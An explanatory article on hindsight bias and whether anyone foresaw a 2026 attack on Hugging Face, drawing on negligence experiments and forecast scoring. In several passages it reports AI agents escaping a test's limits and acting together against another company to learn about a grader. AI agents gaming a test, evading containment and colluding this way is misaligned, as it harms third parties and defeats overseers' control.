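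Fischhoff also describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth on real predictions. Shortly before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

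Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 people, found a clear effect (*d* = 0.60), but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers that feature hindsight bias, in subjects including medicine, elections and sport. Given that much research, the bias is probably real, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

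Little of this research is about AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report related experiments on how people judge cause, blame and foreseeability when an AI system is one link in a chain of events that ends in harm, including how those judgments were tested with AIs that decided more or less for themselves. They mainly studied which link people hold responsible, which is a separate question from whether knowing about the harm makes it look more predictable.

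The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to answer this question, because its panellists recorded their forecasts about major AI accidents only weeks before the attack. It could ask them now what they had forecast and compare their memories with the record, as Fischhoff and Beyth did. This test can't be used on commentators who never wrote down an estimate.

### Hindsight in a negligence case

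In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight affects decisions about liability. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to raise the bridge in winter if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cause $1 million of damage.

Students followed a rule that American courts often use to define reasonable care. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is smaller than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$:

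$$B<P\times L$$

With these figures, the city should pay for the operator if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent a year.

Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, and 6 of them (24 percent) thought the city should hire an operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 29 of them (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge in the trial recording had told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

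For about half of the trial group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning had almost no effect. Fifty-six percent of those who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't.

With so few students, the real gap between the hearing and the trial could be from about 11 to 54 points. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since people are more likely to look for someone to blame in a trial. But the students in the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, so hindsight probably played a part.

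Newer and larger studies have had similar results. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and found that a harmful outcome made participants think the harm had been more probable, which led them to see more negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case also considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

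In both versions of Kamin and Rachlinski's story, students also saw a memorandum in which the city's disaster commission listed flooding among the new bridge's hazards and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Three quarters of the students who decided in advance still thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. So even if somebody had warned OpenAI, a court that applied this rule would still need to know how probable the harm looked at the time and how much it would have cost to prevent.

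### A test for claims of foresight

A claim of foresight has to be checkable, like any other forecast. It needs a dated record from before the event, a specific outcome, a deadline and ideally a probability. Without a probability, "AI agents could attack companies" is true whether the chance is 1 percent or 90 percent. The test must also count the person's failed warnings.

That last requirement is the easiest to forget. Journalists look for people who predicted an event after it has happened, so they find the successful warnings and have no reason to look for the others. A simple way to judge a whole record is the Brier score, which compares each stated probability $p_i$ with the outcome $o_i$. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

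$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. As an invented example, suppose Anna and Ben each predict whether 20 different AI harms will happen within a year. Anna gives every harm a 90 percent chance and Ben gives every harm 10 percent. Two of them happen. Anna's score is

$$\frac{2\times0.1^2+18\times0.9^2}{20}=0.73$$

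and Ben's is

$$\frac{2\times0.9^2+18\times0.1^2}{20}=0.09$$

Ben was much more accurate than Anna over the full list, but a journalist who looked only at the two harms that happened would think Anna had foreseen them and Ben had missed them.

Sometimes people listen to a warning and prevent the harm, and counting that warning as a failure would be unfair to the person who gave it. A warning without a deadline has the opposite problem, because it can never be counted as one.

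In 2015, for example, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman said at a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with some great companies in the meantime, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The remark is dated and gives a rough probability, but it could go centuries without being proved right or wrong.

### Applying the test to the Hugging Face attack

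General public unease fails the test because it doesn't identify a particular harm. In October 2025, most Americans expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes, a description that could fit thousands of different events.

Researchers' written warnings are better evidence that harms were foreseen. Abungu cites *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Alan Chan and colleagues, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (February 2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. In his own article, published on 7 April 2026, three months before the attack, he warns that autonomous agents may injure people by behaving in ways their developers never foresaw.

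All three have a date and concern the type of system that attacked Hugging Face. But Abungu's opening examples are a hospital agent that wrongly delays heart surgery and a home agent that turns on a stove while the resident is asleep. He gives no probability that either will happen, and neither involves breaking into a computer.

The warnings that do include probabilities are about different events. Courthouse News describes a June 2023 lawsuit whose plaintiffs mainly objected to OpenAI's use of personal data. They also cited a survey of AI experts, writing that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026 meet more of the requirements, but they were about a far more destructive event.

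Whether a record matches the attack also depends on how much detail the description of the attack includes.

| Description of the attack | Closest record from before it |
|---|---|
| AI had a harmful effect that nobody intended | Surveys of the general public |
| AI took part in a cyberattack | OpenAI's own warnings over nearly a decade |
| AI agents did harm that nobody instructed | Research papers from 2023 to April 2026 |
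| OpenAI's agents got around the limits of a test | Signs inside OpenAI in May and June 2026 |
| Hundreds of agents attacked a company together to learn about a grader | None of the records above |

Adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, and usually makes it less so. Credit for foreseeing that agents would do harm without being instructed to therefore doesn't automatically extend to foreseeing that hundreds of them would work together.

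Cotra's reaction shows how hard the details were to guess. She knew about the attack before she investigated it, but Techdirt recounts that she still expected to find that a few agents had broken out to steal answer keys and perhaps left notes for one another. She was wrong about the scale, the amount of communication and the motive. If an AI safety specialist could make those mistakes after the first announcement, few people probably had a detailed and accurate expectation in advance.

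OpenAI's staff had the most specific information, and they had it before the attack. That helps California, although the staff had only seen agents misbehave and had not predicted that they would attack another company. It doesn't support commentators' claim that everyone knew, because the public learned about the misbehavior only after the attack.

Researchers cannot complete the last step, counting the failed warnings, from articles written after the attack. They would have to collect every prediction about AI agents from, say, 2023 to June 2026, and score the ones with deadlines. They should choose their search terms without regard to what happened in July, because a search for "agents that collude" would mostly find the people who turned out to be right.

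### Precautions without a detailed prediction

People who gave general warnings can reasonably reply that they never claimed to know the details, and that precautions can be justified without them, just as a building needs fire exits even if nobody can say where a fire will start.

The rule in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment supports them, because $P$ is the chance of the harm by any route. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for agents to escape from a test and damage another company, each with a 1 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

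$$1-0.99^{20}\approx18\%$$

A forecaster would be right to call each route very unlikely, but a precaution that blocks all 20 would still be worth taking if it cost a tenth of the expected damage. Better isolation or closer monitoring might block most of them. OpenAI therefore had a reason to watch the agents more carefully, whether or not it could predict the message board or the agents' interest in the grader.

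Some critics would require even less foresight from the public. A columnist in the L.A. Times points out that aircraft and medicine makers have to show a product is safe before selling it, and compares AI to a six-winged jet that Boeing sells tickets for without a test flight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the columnist that governments could pause the use of an AI product until it is reasonably certain not to cause harm. Under such a rule, the company would have to show that the risk was low, and the public wouldn't have to predict anything.

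The reply has limits, though, because a warning with no probability doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend, and a company that took every conceivable precaution would never finish a test. If the 20 routes each had a 0.1 percent chance, the total would be only 2 percent, and the same precaution would cost more than it saved. A developer can't tell from general warnings which of these two situations it is in.

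Even a safety test depends on some idea of what might go wrong. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told the same columnist that developers have been testing AI systems one at a time and have no framework for what to do if the systems team up. A developer that tested each of its agents separately in June 2026 might have passed them all as safe and still been unprepared for what they did together in July.
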